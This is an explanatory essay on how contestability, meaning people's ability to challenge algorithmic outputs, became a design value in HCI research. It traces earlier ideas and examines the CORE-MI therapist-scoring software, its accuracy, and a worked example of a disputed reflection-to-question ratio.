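# How contestability became a design value in human-computer interaction research

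## What does contestability mean, and what problem was it meant to solve?

A system is contestable if people can challenge its outputs, and in wider senses of the term its rules and design, with a real chance of changing them. Between 2017 and 2019, a small group of researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers, began to treat contestability as something to build into software that scores people or makes predictions about them. They worried that professionals might defer to such software against their own judgement, and that people's jobs or benefits might depend on an output they had no way to dispute.

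Suppose a counsellor records a session with a client, and software at her clinic uses the recording to score the quality of her work. The score is low, and she thinks it is wrong. The client broke down halfway through and the counsellor chose to stay quiet for several minutes, so the software found few of the open questions and reflections that raise a score. Her screen shows the number and a chart, but she can find nowhere to mark the score as mistaken or add what she knows about the session. She also cannot tell whether her manager has seen it. The 2017 paper on contestability arose from work on a real system of this kind, CORE-MI.

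### Predictions and written rules

A programmer could have written the scoring as a rule, such as deducting a point for each piece of unrequested advice. The counsellor could then read the rule, find out who chose it and argue that it is bad. Engineers built older expert systems this way, ideally from the knowledge of skilled practitioners, as Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan explain in *Shaping Our Tools*, a book chapter on predictive software in the professions.

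A machine-learning system derives its rules from data instead. The developers of CORE-MI had 1,825 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling meant to draw out a client's own reasons for change. Atkins reports in *Automated reporting on therapist's fidelity to motivational interviewing* that 356 of those sessions came with detailed codes for what the counsellor had done, and that the algorithms learned from them to assign such codes from words and manner of speaking. A low score from such a system means, roughly, that the session resembles sessions that earned poor codes, so long silences could lower a score without anyone having decided that they are bad.

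That makes disagreement harder. Even experts cannot read the rules that some models, such as neural networks, have learned, so they have to infer them by comparing inputs with outputs. Kluttz and colleagues add that a model's behaviour can vary from case to case and over time. They also distinguish predictions that anyone can check from predictions that imitate expert judgement. A hospital's records show whether a patient came back within thirty days, but it takes medical training to say whether a patient has pneumonia. The quality of a counselling session is also a matter of judgement, and no later test will settle it. When the counsellor disputes her score, she is comparing her own trained judgement with a statistical imitation of other people's judgement.

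### The parties to a decision

The clinic's software is a decision-support system, which means it gives a person a prediction or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to them. A supervisor reads the score and then decides whether to send someone for retraining.

At least four parties influence such a decision or are affected by it. The developer picks the training data and designs the screen. The expert user is a professional who works with the system directly. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, who may never see the system. The manager or institution buys the software and decides what a low score leads to. The invented counsellor is both expert user and decision subject. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Conceptualising Contestability* that the therapists in the 2017 paper were both as well.

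The person who uses a system and the person it evaluates are usually different people. A lawyer who uses software to sort documents is an expert user and is not evaluated by it. Houston's school district, by contrast, used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate its teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The private company behind EVAAS kept its source code and methods as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union went to court. According to *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), a paper for a 2019 workshop, they argued successfully that the secrecy left them unable to meaningfully challenge their dismissals and so violated their right to due process. A better interface would have done little for these teachers, who needed information and a hearing. Researchers have used "contestability" both for this need and for the lawyer's need for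 a tool she can question while she works.

### Contestability and its neighbours

Transparency is openness about a system's existence, data, rules or outputs. The clinic could be transparent by telling staff that software scores their sessions, by publishing how the scoring works, or by letting each counsellor see the data it holds on her. Kluttz and colleagues find these kinds of transparency in separate American laws. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires public notice that a federal record system exists, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the rejection.

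Explainability is a system's ability to give people understandable reasons for its outputs. From an explanation, the counsellor might learn that her score fell because she asked only two open questions in fifty minutes. She would then know what to dispute but would still have no process for disputing it.

A human in the loop is a person who reviews or approves a machine's outputs before or after they take effect. At the clinic, this could be the supervisor, who looks over every score before it enters a personnel file. She may approve them all without playing any recordings, which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The counsellor may also never get to speak to her. Lyons and colleagues quote two academics who, in commenting on an Australian policy proposal, wanted a right to human review even where a human had made the final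 decision.

Contestability, which Kluttz and colleagues define as "the ability to challenge machine predictions", gives the counsellor herself a way to act. A comment box that nobody reads would not meet the definition used here, because it offers no real chance of change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that suffices to start a review from evidence that suffices to overturn the result, and adopt the first, easier standard. The clinic would meet that standard if a well-founded objection obliged someone to listen to the session again, even if the score didn't change.

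Whether a person must understand an output to contest it depends on what she is contesting. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) adopts the view that people can challenge decisions without fully knowing how they were made. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) agree when only the output is being contested, since a rejected applicant can object to the rejection whatever the reason for it. But they hold that nobody can contest the reasoning behind an output, or the model as a whole, without some explanation. Explanation may also be far from sufficient. According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a challenger needs access to evidence, a forum that will hear the case, clear standards for judging it and a remedy that works.

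Contestability is also easy to confuse with "recourse", the term computer scientists use for advice on what a person could change to get a better result next time, such as asking more open questions. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offering recourse means assuming that the decision was right, whereas someone who contests a decision presumes that it may be wrong.

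### What a person can challenge

The counsellor might want the clinic to correct the score, reverse the decision her supervisor made using it, or change how the system scores everyone. Jin and Salehi (2024) make the same distinction in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, a study of how American public defenders scrutinise forensic software. Drawing on earlier research, they write that people may contest an individual output, a decision made with the help of outputs, or the system as a whole.

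A little notation from Freiesleben and colleagues helps to keep these apart. In simplified form, an automated decision d follows the rule

d = 1 if p(x) > τ, and d = 0 otherwise.

Here x is the recorded facts about a person, p(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that she has the property in question, and τ is the threshold the institution has chosen. At the clinic, x would be the processed recording, p(x) the estimated probability that the session met the standard for good counselling, and τ the probability below which a counsellor is due for retraining.

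Correcting an output means showing that x or p(x) is wrong. For example, the speech recogniser may have attributed the client's words to the counsellor, or the model may be wrong about sessions with long silences because its training data included few of them. An expert user could make this correction immediately if the interface allowed it.

An appeal against a decision comes later and goes to someone with the authority to reverse it. In the formula the decision follows automatically, but at the clinic a supervisor decides what to do about the score, and she can make mistakes of her own. She might order retraining because of one bad session out of forty, and the counsellor would then have grounds for appeal even if the score were accurate. Huang and Grote observe that a person with discretion may also make up for a poor prediction.

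Someone who challenges the rules disputes τ, the standard of good counselling that the model has learned, or the use of such software on staff at all. Leofante and colleagues use an imaginary bank to show how a challenge can move from a single case to a rule. The bank's software counts applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and no career breaks. It grants loans to those applicants and refuses everyone else. A parent whose only break was parental leave can ask the bank to reconsider her own application. She can also object that parental leave should not count as a break, and if the bank changes the rule accordingly, every later applicant in her position benefits.

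The difference matters in practice because success at one level may leave the others unchanged. If the clinic's model marks down every long silence, the counsellor could win forty corrections and still face the same error in the next session. Lyons and colleagues similarly argue in *Designing for Contestation* that reviews of individual decisions may never expose a bias that runs through the whole system, and that third-party audits may be better at finding it.

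### Why designers took it up

A design value is a quality, such as privacy or accessibility, that designers aim for on ethical or political grounds. If contestability is one, then a page that shows scores but gives people no way to object to them has a defect, even if the scores are accurate. Kluttz and colleagues also expected practical benefits. They feared that professionals would rely too heavily on software, lose skill and influence to the engineers who built it, and still take the blame when it failed. They proposed letting users question and correct a system from within, as part of their ordinary work, whereas policies built around explanation left challenges to separate appeals.

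Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A clinic where a supervisor makes the final decision may well fall outside that wording, so design could matter more than law for decision-support systems. In 2019 the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the public responses and found that respondents disagreed about whether contestability was a principle in its own right or a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy.

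Much of the early discussion took place in very short texts. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the branch of HCI that studies groups and organisations, and its main conference has the same name. Conferences are a main place of publication in both fields, and researchers commonly use a brief paper or a workshop to name a problem before anyone has studied it at length. A workshop brings interested researchers together, often for a single day, around a written proposal such as *The Changing Contours of "Participation" in Data-driven, Algorithmic Ecosystems* (2018), written for that year's CSCW conference. The format spreads a vocabulary quickly but leaves little room for evidence. *Designing Contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) and the text for the 2019 workshop on the subject are each five pages long, so readers can expect proposals and worked cases from them, but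 not tests.

The main texts appeared in this order:

- June 2017: Hirsch and colleagues presented *Designing Contestability* at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in Edinburgh.
- 2017: Kristen Vaccaro and Karrie Karahalios wrote a workshop paper on appeals against algorithms, which drew on courts, credit scoring and insurance claims, as Lyons and colleagues recount.
- June 2018: Hirsch, Soma and colleagues (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, reported how 21 counsellors and trainees responded to CORE-MI.
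- January 2019: Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) posted *Shaping Our Tools*, which they revised that summer with clinical software as its case; the published chapter deals with lawyers and predictive coding, software trained to find the relevant documents in a lawsuit.
- 2019: Marco Almada argued at a conference on AI and law that designers should build systems so that users and third parties can obtain human intervention, again as Lyons and colleagues report.
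- November 2019: Vaccaro, Karahalios and colleagues (2019) published *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems*, the text for a workshop at CSCW in Austin, Texas.

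## Which earlier ideas about disagreeing with computers did it build on?

In a 2017 paper, lead author Tad Hirsch and his colleagues called contestability a new principle for designing systems that evaluate human behaviour. By then, HCI researchers had already built programs that users could overrule and retrain. A critic of office software had objected that the software forced a manager's categories on staff, and a legal scholar had warned that programmers were rewriting public policy. Hirsch himself had written a doctoral thesis on what he called "contestational design".

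How new the principle was depends on what these earlier traditions allowed people to challenge. Whether researchers writing from 2017 to 2019 drew on those traditions is a separate question. A citation, or a researcher who worked in both areas, is evidence that they did, but a similar idea alone is not.

### Sharing control with a program

In the 1990s HCI researchers disagreed about how much software should do without being asked. Some built "agents" that watched users and acted for them. Others preferred direct manipulation, in which nothing happens until the user clicks, drags or types. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the program or the user can take the next step. Several deal with disagreement. Users should be able to start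 and stop an automated service easily, a wrong guess should cause them little trouble, and designers should expect users to finish or correct the program's work.

Horvitz tried out the principles on LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. Let b be what she gains if the calendar opens when she wants it, and c what she loses if it opens when she doesn't. (Horvitz works with four separate utilities, and b and c are differences between them.) Opening the calendar is worthwhile on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

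p > c / (b + c).

If an unwanted calendar does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should act once p passes one quarter. It could also ask first. A needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless action, but when she does want the action, asking helps her less than just doing it. LookOut therefore had two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. If the user answered "no" or "go away", an animated assistant nodded and disappeared. A user who disliked LookOut's general behaviour could change the values it assigned to harm and good, or set the thresholds directly.

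LookOut's users could therefore adjust the equivalent of τ, the threshold that the counsellor in the earlier example cannot change. But Horvitz had an easier problem. Every gain and loss in his calculation falls on the user, so nobody else has a reason to refuse her correction. The clinic's manager has his own purposes for the score, and a counsellor could defeat them by dismissing it or lowering the threshold for retraining. Horvitz's principles don't address that kind of conflict.

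### Teaching a program by correcting it

LookOut learned mostly by watching its user, whereas in interactive machine learning users teach a model on purpose. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the slow process this approach was meant to replace. Machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures into clusters and showed the results to biochemists, who objected that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small. The specialists then recomputed all the clusters for the next meeting. In an interactive system, the model changes slightly after each correction and the user sees the effect at once. With Crayons, the 2003 system that introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to HCI, a user brushes over parts of a photograph to mark them as foreground or background. She sees how the program divides up the rest and brushes again where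 it is wrong.

Users wanted to do more than label examples. In one of the studies that Amershi and colleagues review, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups that explained how a program had classified emails, and asked for any feedback that might correct its mistakes. They collected about 500 comments, including suggestions of new features for the program to consider and objections that it gave a feature too much or too little weight.

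Kulesza and colleagues later built a classifier that could answer questions about why it had filed a message under one topic and not another. It might show a bar chart in which the word "job" counted more towards "news" than towards "résumés", and a user who disagreed could adjust the bars. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but all of them had difficulty correcting the classifier's reasoning, because there were thousands of words to choose from and changing one could alter predictions about messages that seemed unrelated.

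This work came close to what Hirsch and colleagues would propose, since Kulesza's participants could challenge the reasoning behind an output as well as the output itself. The main difference is in the authority of the person making the correction. Amershi and colleagues wanted better user experiences and more effective learning systems, and both aims justify treating the user as the authority, because someone who sorts her own email knows where it belongs. A counsellor who disputes her own score may well be right, but she would also benefit from a higher one. Somebody has to decide whether her correction should count, and earlier work in interactive machine learning had not required a procedure for that.

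The influence of interactive machine learning is documented. The 2017 paper presents its case as an example of how hard it is to create interactive machine-learning systems. Kluttz and colleagues cite Amershi's survey and Stumpf's experiments for the view that contestable systems help people understand the tools they use. They don't cite Horvitz, so the link to mixed-initiative design is inferred only from the similarity between the ideas.

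### Who chooses the categories

CSCW researchers had argued about conflicts between staff and managers since the early 1990s. Their best-known dispute concerned The Coordinator, an office message system based on the ideas of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Winograd and Flores started from speech act theory, a philosophical account of how people do things by speaking, such as making a request or a promise. Software of the time could not distinguish requests from promises from the text alone, so The Coordinator made senders choose a label from a short menu. It then tracked who had committed to what.

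Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that the labels carried "an agenda of discipline and control". Employees had to restate what they meant in someone else's terms, and the system kept a record that others in the organisation could hold them to. Suchman compared these employees with the teenagers in a lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who called themselves "hotrodders". Adults had categorised them as teenagers, but "hotrodder" was their own word, and they decided who counted as one. Suchman likewise treated refusing to use imposed categories as resistance, and pointed to field reports that users of The Coordinator took up some of its features and ignored others.

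Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business from the cash in his pocket. When the business grew and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of the year, he needed proper accounts. Winograd argued that shared categories let people cooperate at a distance, and that firms and clerks could not do business with one another if each invented their own accounting categories. But he conceded that explicit structure had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for communication among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also conceded that designers could represent people's work successfully only if those people took part.

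In *Speech Acts and Voices*, her reply to Winograd and twelve other commentators, Suchman (1995) asked who defined categories and for whom, but did not object to categories as such. She thought the Coordinator's categories expressed managers' concerns but were presented as universal. By this stage both sides accepted that the people a scheme described should have a say, but they still disagreed about what could justify the scheme. Winograd was content with a theory if the structure built on it proved useful in practice. Suchman replied that even if a scheme regulated an organisation effectively, she would still ask whose interests the resulting order represented.

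Suchman's argument fits the counsellor's case well. Software like CORE-MI also depends on a set of categories, such as "open question" and "reflection", but it assigns the labels itself, whereas The Coordinator let people choose what kind of message they were sending. A counsellor who follows Suchman would question not only her score but also who decided what good counselling consists of. However, the dispute gave the counsellor no way to press that question. Users of The Coordinator could ignore the parts they disliked, but the clinic's software scores a counsellor whether she cooperates or not. Kluttz and colleagues cite neither Suchman nor Winograd, so again there is a strong resemblance but no evidence of influence.

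### Making hidden algorithms visible

Users of The Coordinator could see its categories on the screen, but two decades later many people relied on systems that ranked or filtered information out of sight. In a study published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues showed Facebook users how an algorithm had selected the posts in their News Feed. According to Kluttz and colleagues, this had lasting effects on how participants used Facebook to influence the algorithm. Eslami and Karrie Karahalios later described several studies in which designs that exposed algorithmic reasoning helped users understand the system and sometimes changed their behaviour.

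A person who knows that her clicks affect the feed can try to steer it, but only by changing her own behaviour and hoping that the algorithm responds. She can't tell Facebook that a ranking is wrong and expect an answer. Even so, this work has one of the clearest links to contestability. Kluttz and colleagues cite it, and Karahalios later co-wrote the 2017 paper on appeals against algorithms and the text of the 2019 workshop.

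More than a year before *Designing Contestability*, Wagenknecht, Lee and colleagues (2016) asked participants in a CSCW workshop how designers could build in accountability so that workers, customers and others would have recourse against an unfair algorithm. They did not propose an answer, but they observed in *Algorithms at Work* that people who portray algorithms as objective and fair discourage others from questioning them. One of their examples was Uber, whose algorithm assigned passengers without taking drivers' preferences into account.

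Human-data interaction, a field that Richard Mortier and colleagues proposed in 2014, has three themes. Legibility means that people can understand the data about them and what others infer from it. Agency means that they can act on that knowledge, for example by correcting the data or the inferences. Negotiability means that they can revisit arrangements about their data as circumstances change. These themes cover much of what the counsellor needs. But the field grew out of concern about personal data, and it offers less help when both sides accept the data and disagree about a professional judgement. Hirsch and colleagues also used the word "legibility", for how well users can interpret a system's behaviour, but this doesn't show that they borrowed it from human-data interaction. Kluttz and colleagues do not cite the field.

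### Design as political conflict

Judging by its name, the most obvious predecessor is Hirsch's own thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Contestational Design*. Hirsch (2008) uses the term for design work that takes sides in a political conflict, "often at the expense of another" party. One of his two cases was TXTmob, a text-message service that he developed with activists for protests at the 2004 American party conventions. About 250 people used it at the Democratic convention in Boston and nearly 6,000 at the Republican one in New York. The other was Dialup Radio, which he developed with a civil society organisation in Zimbabwe, where the government tightly controlled the media. Activists could record programmes of about three minutes for people to hear by telephone.

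Hirsch took his theory from the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who holds that conflict is a permanent and central part of democracy. He contrasted this with participatory design, which began with Scandinavian trade unions in the 1970s and involves the people affected in the design process. Much of that work aimed at consensus through rational discussion. Hirsch wanted designers to act as combatants who try to win over opponents.

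Despite the similar name, contestability is a different idea because it gives the weaker party a way to object inside the tool. Hirsch's thesis had no need for this, since the protesters used TXTmob against opponents outside the system and were not disputing TXTmob itself. His activist designer also owed loyalty to one side, while a contestable scoring tool has to work for both a counsellor and her manager when they disagree. The connection between the two ideas is mainly biographical. After his doctorate, Hirsch held posts at Intel and the University of Washington, according to Northeastern University, where he later taught. He likely carried over the expectation that people with unequal power will disagree about technology.

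Other designers and scholars worked from similar premises. Hackers & Designers' *Introduction Figuring Things Out Together* places Hirsch alongside Carl DiSalvo, author of *Adversarial Design* (2012), among theorists who drew on Mouffe and Jacques Rancière and valued difference over consensus. In a 2016 essay, Kate Crawford asked whether an algorithm can be agonistic, Mouffe's term for a politics that accepts lasting conflict between legitimate opponents. Ranking and recommendation algorithms pick winners from contests over information by rules that are mostly hidden, so Crawford suggested looking beyond the calculation to the places where people dispute it. These writers considered more of a system open to challenge than most HCI researchers did, including its purposes and the interests behind it. They had less to offer someone who wanted a particular result changed quickly. Kluttz and colleagues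 cite neither DiSalvo nor Crawford.

People can also link an idea to earlier ones after the fact. In *The Right to Contestation*, Collins, Redström and Rozendaal derive the contestation of algorithms from repair, arguing that people who fixed faulty products were already contesting bad design. The comparison may be useful to designers, but it doesn't show what Hirsch and colleagues had in mind.

### Due process and the right to object

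Lawyers had long dealt with disputes over individual decisions. In American law, due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something they are entitled to. Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) examined what happens when public agencies automate such decisions. In a passage that Kluttz and colleagues quote, she warned that agencies hand rulemaking power to programmers "who can, and do, alter established policy when embedding it into code". Officials can't see the rules in the code, so they don't notice when the system departs from the policy they think they are applying. Kluttz and colleagues also cite her for a case in which an expert system's engineering rules displaced caseworkers' values.

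This gives a person strong grounds for a challenge, because she can argue that the program applied a rule the agency never adopted. But the argument works only if there is an official rule to compare with the code. The model at the counsellor's clinic learned from scored sessions, and there may be no written policy on long silences for it to contradict. A hearing also takes place outside the software, often after the harm is done.

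Several American privacy and credit laws let people see the information an organisation uses about them and have it corrected, which allows them to challenge the recorded facts that go into a decision. Kluttz and colleagues acknowledge that they drew on these laws, and they treat the ability to contest decisions as central to these rights. The word "contestable" was also in use before 2017. In a 2016 essay that they quote, Mireille Hildebrandt argued that European data protection law required algorithmic decisions with serious effects to be "comprehensible as well as contestable", though other scholars thought the law required much less.

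Citron's influence on the later texts is well documented. She wrote about public agencies and the policies they were supposed to follow, but Kluttz and colleagues cite her to support their worry that professionals will lose influence to engineers. They thus used her concern about government as part of their case for giving lawyers and doctors software whose outputs they could contest.

### What was new in 2017

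Others had designed for disagreement and called for contestable algorithmic decisions before Hirsch and colleagues, so their claim to a new principle holds up better in a narrower form. HCI researchers had let users correct a model within the software, but mostly assumed that the users were working for their own benefit. Suchman, Citron and the political designers understood that the parties might have opposing interests, but the challenges they had in mind took place largely outside the software, through resistance, political campaigns or hearings. Hirsch and colleagues combined these ideas for a machine-learning system that evaluated people at work. They wanted those people to be able to question its assessments and record their disagreement while using it.

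Kluttz and colleagues describe a contestable system that would protect a person's ability to dispute an outcome, as some laws already did. It would go further than those laws by letting users, designers and the people subject to decisions influence how it performs while in use.

Combining these ideas created a problem that the earlier approaches had mostly avoided. LookOut's user had the final say because the calendar was hers, and a hearing has someone appointed to decide between the parties. A counsellor who records an objection in software her employer controls has neither the final say nor anyone appointed to settle the disagreement.

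## How did a tool that scores psychotherapists lead to the idea?

Hirsch and colleagues, who proposed contestability in 2017, were building CORE-MI, software that scores psychotherapists. They wanted its reports to help therapists learn and to help clinics check their work. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the software's purposes as training, supervision and quality assurance. *Developing an Automated Report Card for Addiction Counseling* (Gibson, Gray and colleagues, 2016) had presented it as a report card. A trainee can ignore a practice score she doesn't believe, but she needs some way to dispute it once her employer uses the same score to judge her work. *Designing Contestability*, the 2017 paper by Hirsch and colleagues, addressed this problem.

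### Why therapists seldom get feedback

Motivational interviewing is a common treatment for addiction. Its counsellors draw out the client's own reasons for change because people often defend their drinking when someone tells them to stop. According to *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, the most important techniques are open questions and reflections. An open question invites more than a yes or no. A reflection restates what the client said, sometimes adding a meaning she left unspoken. *Automated evaluation of psychotherapy skills using speech and language technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a client who says the court sent her. "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection, and "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex one.

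Counsellors tend to lose these skills without regular feedback, and good feedback requires somebody to listen to their sessions. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, Houck, Moyers and colleagues tell raters to go through each recording three times. The rater first listens without stopping and scores the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy. She then divides the conversation into utterances, each expressing a single thought, and finally codes each one.

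Human raters take a long time to code therapy sessions. Flemotomos and colleagues cite an estimate that a rater needs about three months of training and then up to two hours to code 20 minutes of conversation. *Rate My Therapist*, an earlier study of automatic empathy ratings, gives estimates of 85 to 120 minutes for the same length of conversation. Raters also quit or graduate, and their replacements need training. CORE-MI later processed 4,268 sessions at one university counselling centre, with an average length of 50 minutes. At these rates, coding them by hand would have taken between 15,000 and 21,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

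The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, is a quicker method. A rater usually listens once to a random 20-minute segment and codes only the counsellor. In their manual, *Revised Global Scales*, Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that the MITI cannot detect expert or especially sophisticated practice, and that expert users sometimes find it frustrating. They say raters can't capture the subtler elements reliably. A skilled therapist may therefore reasonably object to the scale itself, even if the rater has applied it correctly.

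Most clinics use neither method routinely. Feedback often relies on trainees' own reports and reaches them long after the session, according to *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* (Kleine, Kokje and colleagues, 2023).

### From a recording to a score

The most detailed description of CORE-MI covers the version that ran at the counselling centre from September 2017 to March 2020. That version differs in some details from the earlier prototype, which Atkins said used features of the voice as well as words.

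Two microphones hang from the ceiling of the therapist's office. Once she and her client have consented, she starts the recording, which the software then processes. It separates speech from silence and noise, then sorts the speech into two groups by voice, assuming exactly two people are present. A speech recogniser turns each group into text. The software then identifies the therapist by comparing each person's words with typical therapist and client language, and divides the text into utterances.

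A neural network gives each of the therapist's utterances one of nine labels, such as "open question" or "complex reflection". One label, "non-adherent", covers behaviour that motivational interviewing discourages, including confrontation, warnings and advice without permission. A separate model uses the words of both speakers to predict the ratings for the whole session, from 1 to 5.

The therapist receives an interactive report. She can read the transcript, play the recording, hover over anything she said to see its label, and attach notes to particular utterances. The report also gives six measures of how well she followed the method. On each, she earns one point for basic proficiency or two for advanced competency, so the highest overall score is 12.

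| Measure | How the software produces it | What the therapist can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Predicts a rating from the words of the whole session | No particular utterances |
| Spirit of motivational interviewing | Averages predicted ratings for evocation, collaboration and autonomy support | No particular utterances |
| Ratio of reflections to questions | Divides one count by the other | Every utterance counted |
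| Percentage of open questions | Divides open questions by all questions | Every question counted |
| Percentage of complex reflections | Divides complex reflections by all reflections | Every reflection, but not whether it counted as complex |
| Adherence | Finds the share of utterances that fit the method | Every label |

The software produces no report if a recording fails any of four checks. One requires each speaker to do at least 10% of the talking. It catches sessions in which the software has confused the two voices, but it could also withhold a report from a counsellor who had good reason to say very little.

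### How closely it matched human raters

Crisis Now's slides *An Empathic Machine* (2024) report a correlation of 0.65 between machine and human ratings of empathy in a 2015 study, and 0.61 on 20 new sessions. The machine's ratings in the 2015 study therefore accounted for about 42% of the variation in the human ratings (0.65 squared). Software this accurate can help separate generally empathic therapists from unempathic ones, but it will often misjudge individual sessions.

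Flemotomos and colleagues later tested the whole system against human coders. Errors began with the transcript, where the word error rate was 38% in one set of test sessions and 32% in another, though missed fillers such as "uh-huh" inflated both figures. The software mixed up therapist and client in seven of the 112 test sessions.

The researchers also tested the labelling separately, using accurate transcripts that people had typed. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the human coders' labels that the software found with the share of its own labels that were right. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows how well the human coders agreed with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two scales measure different things, so only large differences between the columns mean much.

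| Label | Software against human coders (two test sets) | Human coders against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.83 and 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Closed question | 0.70 and 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Complex reflection | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Simple reflection | 0.27 and 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Non-adherent | 0.16 and 0.27 | 0.61 |

The software was fairly good at finding open questions but poor at telling simple reflections from complex ones. Human coders often disagreed about reflections too, so if a therapist disputes such a label, trained raters may disagree about it as well. In *A Glimpse at the Impact of Low Inter-rater Reliability*, Dunn, Darnell and colleagues simulated how often raters would misjudge a counsellor's proficiency if their reliability was only fair.

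The non-adherent label is more worrying. Human coders agreed on it reasonably well, but the software did badly, partly because it had few examples to learn from. It is also the label a therapist has most reason to resent, since it means she lectured or confronted a client.

The software's ratings of whole sessions were also mixed. For empathy, it matched the human score 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, after the researchers merged the two lowest scores. For collaboration and evocation, which make up two thirds of the "spirit" measure, it matched only about a third of the time. Speech recognition and language models have improved much since then, so a system built today would probably do better. But therapists who used this one would have had good reason to dispute some of their scores.

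### Three design problems

Hirsch and colleagues discussed three problems in designing such a system. The first was giving users an incentive to provide feedback. Interactive machine learning relies on users' corrections, so therapists need a reason to make them. Checking labels is the slow work the software was supposed to save, and most of the benefit goes to whoever uses the system later. A therapist has a much stronger incentive if the score affects her job, but then she has reason to correct only the errors that count against her. If developers retrained the model on those corrections, its scores would become too lenient.

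The second problem was what to show users. Hirsch and colleagues changed their aim from transparency to legibility. A therapist can do little with a neural network's learned rules, but she can use a report that shows which utterances the software counted, how it labelled them, and how the counts led to her score.

The third problem was contestation, which legibility alone doesn't solve. Hirsch and colleagues compared the software with a human supervisor. A trainee who gets a poor evaluation from a supervisor can ask what the supervisor heard, explain what she was trying to do, and perhaps change the supervisor's mind. She can't have this conversation with the software, and other people may trust its score more because a machine produced it. The group made this point in the title of its 2018 interview study, *It's hard to argue with a computer*.

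Some disagreements are about a plain mistake, such as a wrong label, and correcting it settles them. Others require evidence and a counter-narrative, the therapist's own account of the session and why the score misrepresents it. The 2017 paper gives the example of a drunk patient. The therapist might ask mostly short, closed questions because the patient can't follow anything else. The software could label every question correctly and still give a misleading picture of her skill.

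With the later version of CORE-MI, such a case could go wrong in a second way. Houck and colleagues instruct human raters to base their ratings mainly on the counsellor's behaviour, but the software predicts those ratings from the client's words as well, so a rambling client might lower the therapist's empathy score. The therapist couldn't fix this by correcting labels. Her best evidence might not be on the recording. For example, a receptionist might have noticed the client's condition when he arrived. Somebody would have to hear her explanation and decide whether to believe it.

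### A disputed ratio

An invented example shows what even a simple correction involves. Suppose a therapist makes 24 reflections and asks 16 questions in a session. Her ratio of reflections to questions is

24 / 16 = 1.5.

Now suppose that the software labels six of the reflections as questions. It counts 18 reflections and 22 questions, and the ratio becomes

18 / 22 ≈ 0.82.

Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, set the threshold for fair practice at one reflection per question and for good practice at two. *The MIPAM trial*, a study of counselling to increase physical activity among older adults, also treated a ratio above 1 as adequate. By these thresholds, the therapist's true ratio is fair, but the ratio in her report is below standard. If CORE-MI uses the same thresholds, she loses one of 12 possible points.

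Mislabelling does more damage than missing an utterance altogether, because each error lowers the top of the fraction and raises the bottom. Had the software simply missed the six reflections, the ratio would have been 18/16, or about 1.13, and she would still have passed. With m reflections mislabelled as questions, the ratio is

(24 − m) / (16 + m),

which reaches exactly 1 when m is 4. A fifth error takes her below the threshold. So the software can label 35 of these 40 utterances correctly and still give her a failing ratio.

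The same errors can also affect her percentage of open questions. If 10 of her 16 real questions were open and the software counted the six extra ones as closed, the percentage would fall from 62.5% to about 45%.

Errors like these are plausible, though Flemotomos and colleagues mention other confusions as typical, such as open questions with closed ones and simple reflections with complex ones, which would leave the ratio unchanged. But the later system labels utterances from text alone, without the tone of voice that could show whether a counsellor meant "You're worried about your job" as a statement or a question.

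To contest the ratio, the therapist first needs the two counts, because the points alone would not tell her what went wrong. She needs to see and hear the 22 utterances that the software counted as questions, because the transcript may be wrong or ambiguous. She also needs the coding manual's definition of a reflection. To meet the manual's threshold, she needs only two of the six corrections to be accepted, which would bring the counts to 20 and 20.

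CORE-MI gave therapists much of this evidence, including the labels, the transcript and the recording, and let them write a note beside an utterance. But Flemotomos and colleagues do not describe any way for a note to change a label or prompt a new calculation, or say that a supervisor had to read it. The therapist could make a convincing case and still have a ratio of 0.82 in her report.

### The four strategies

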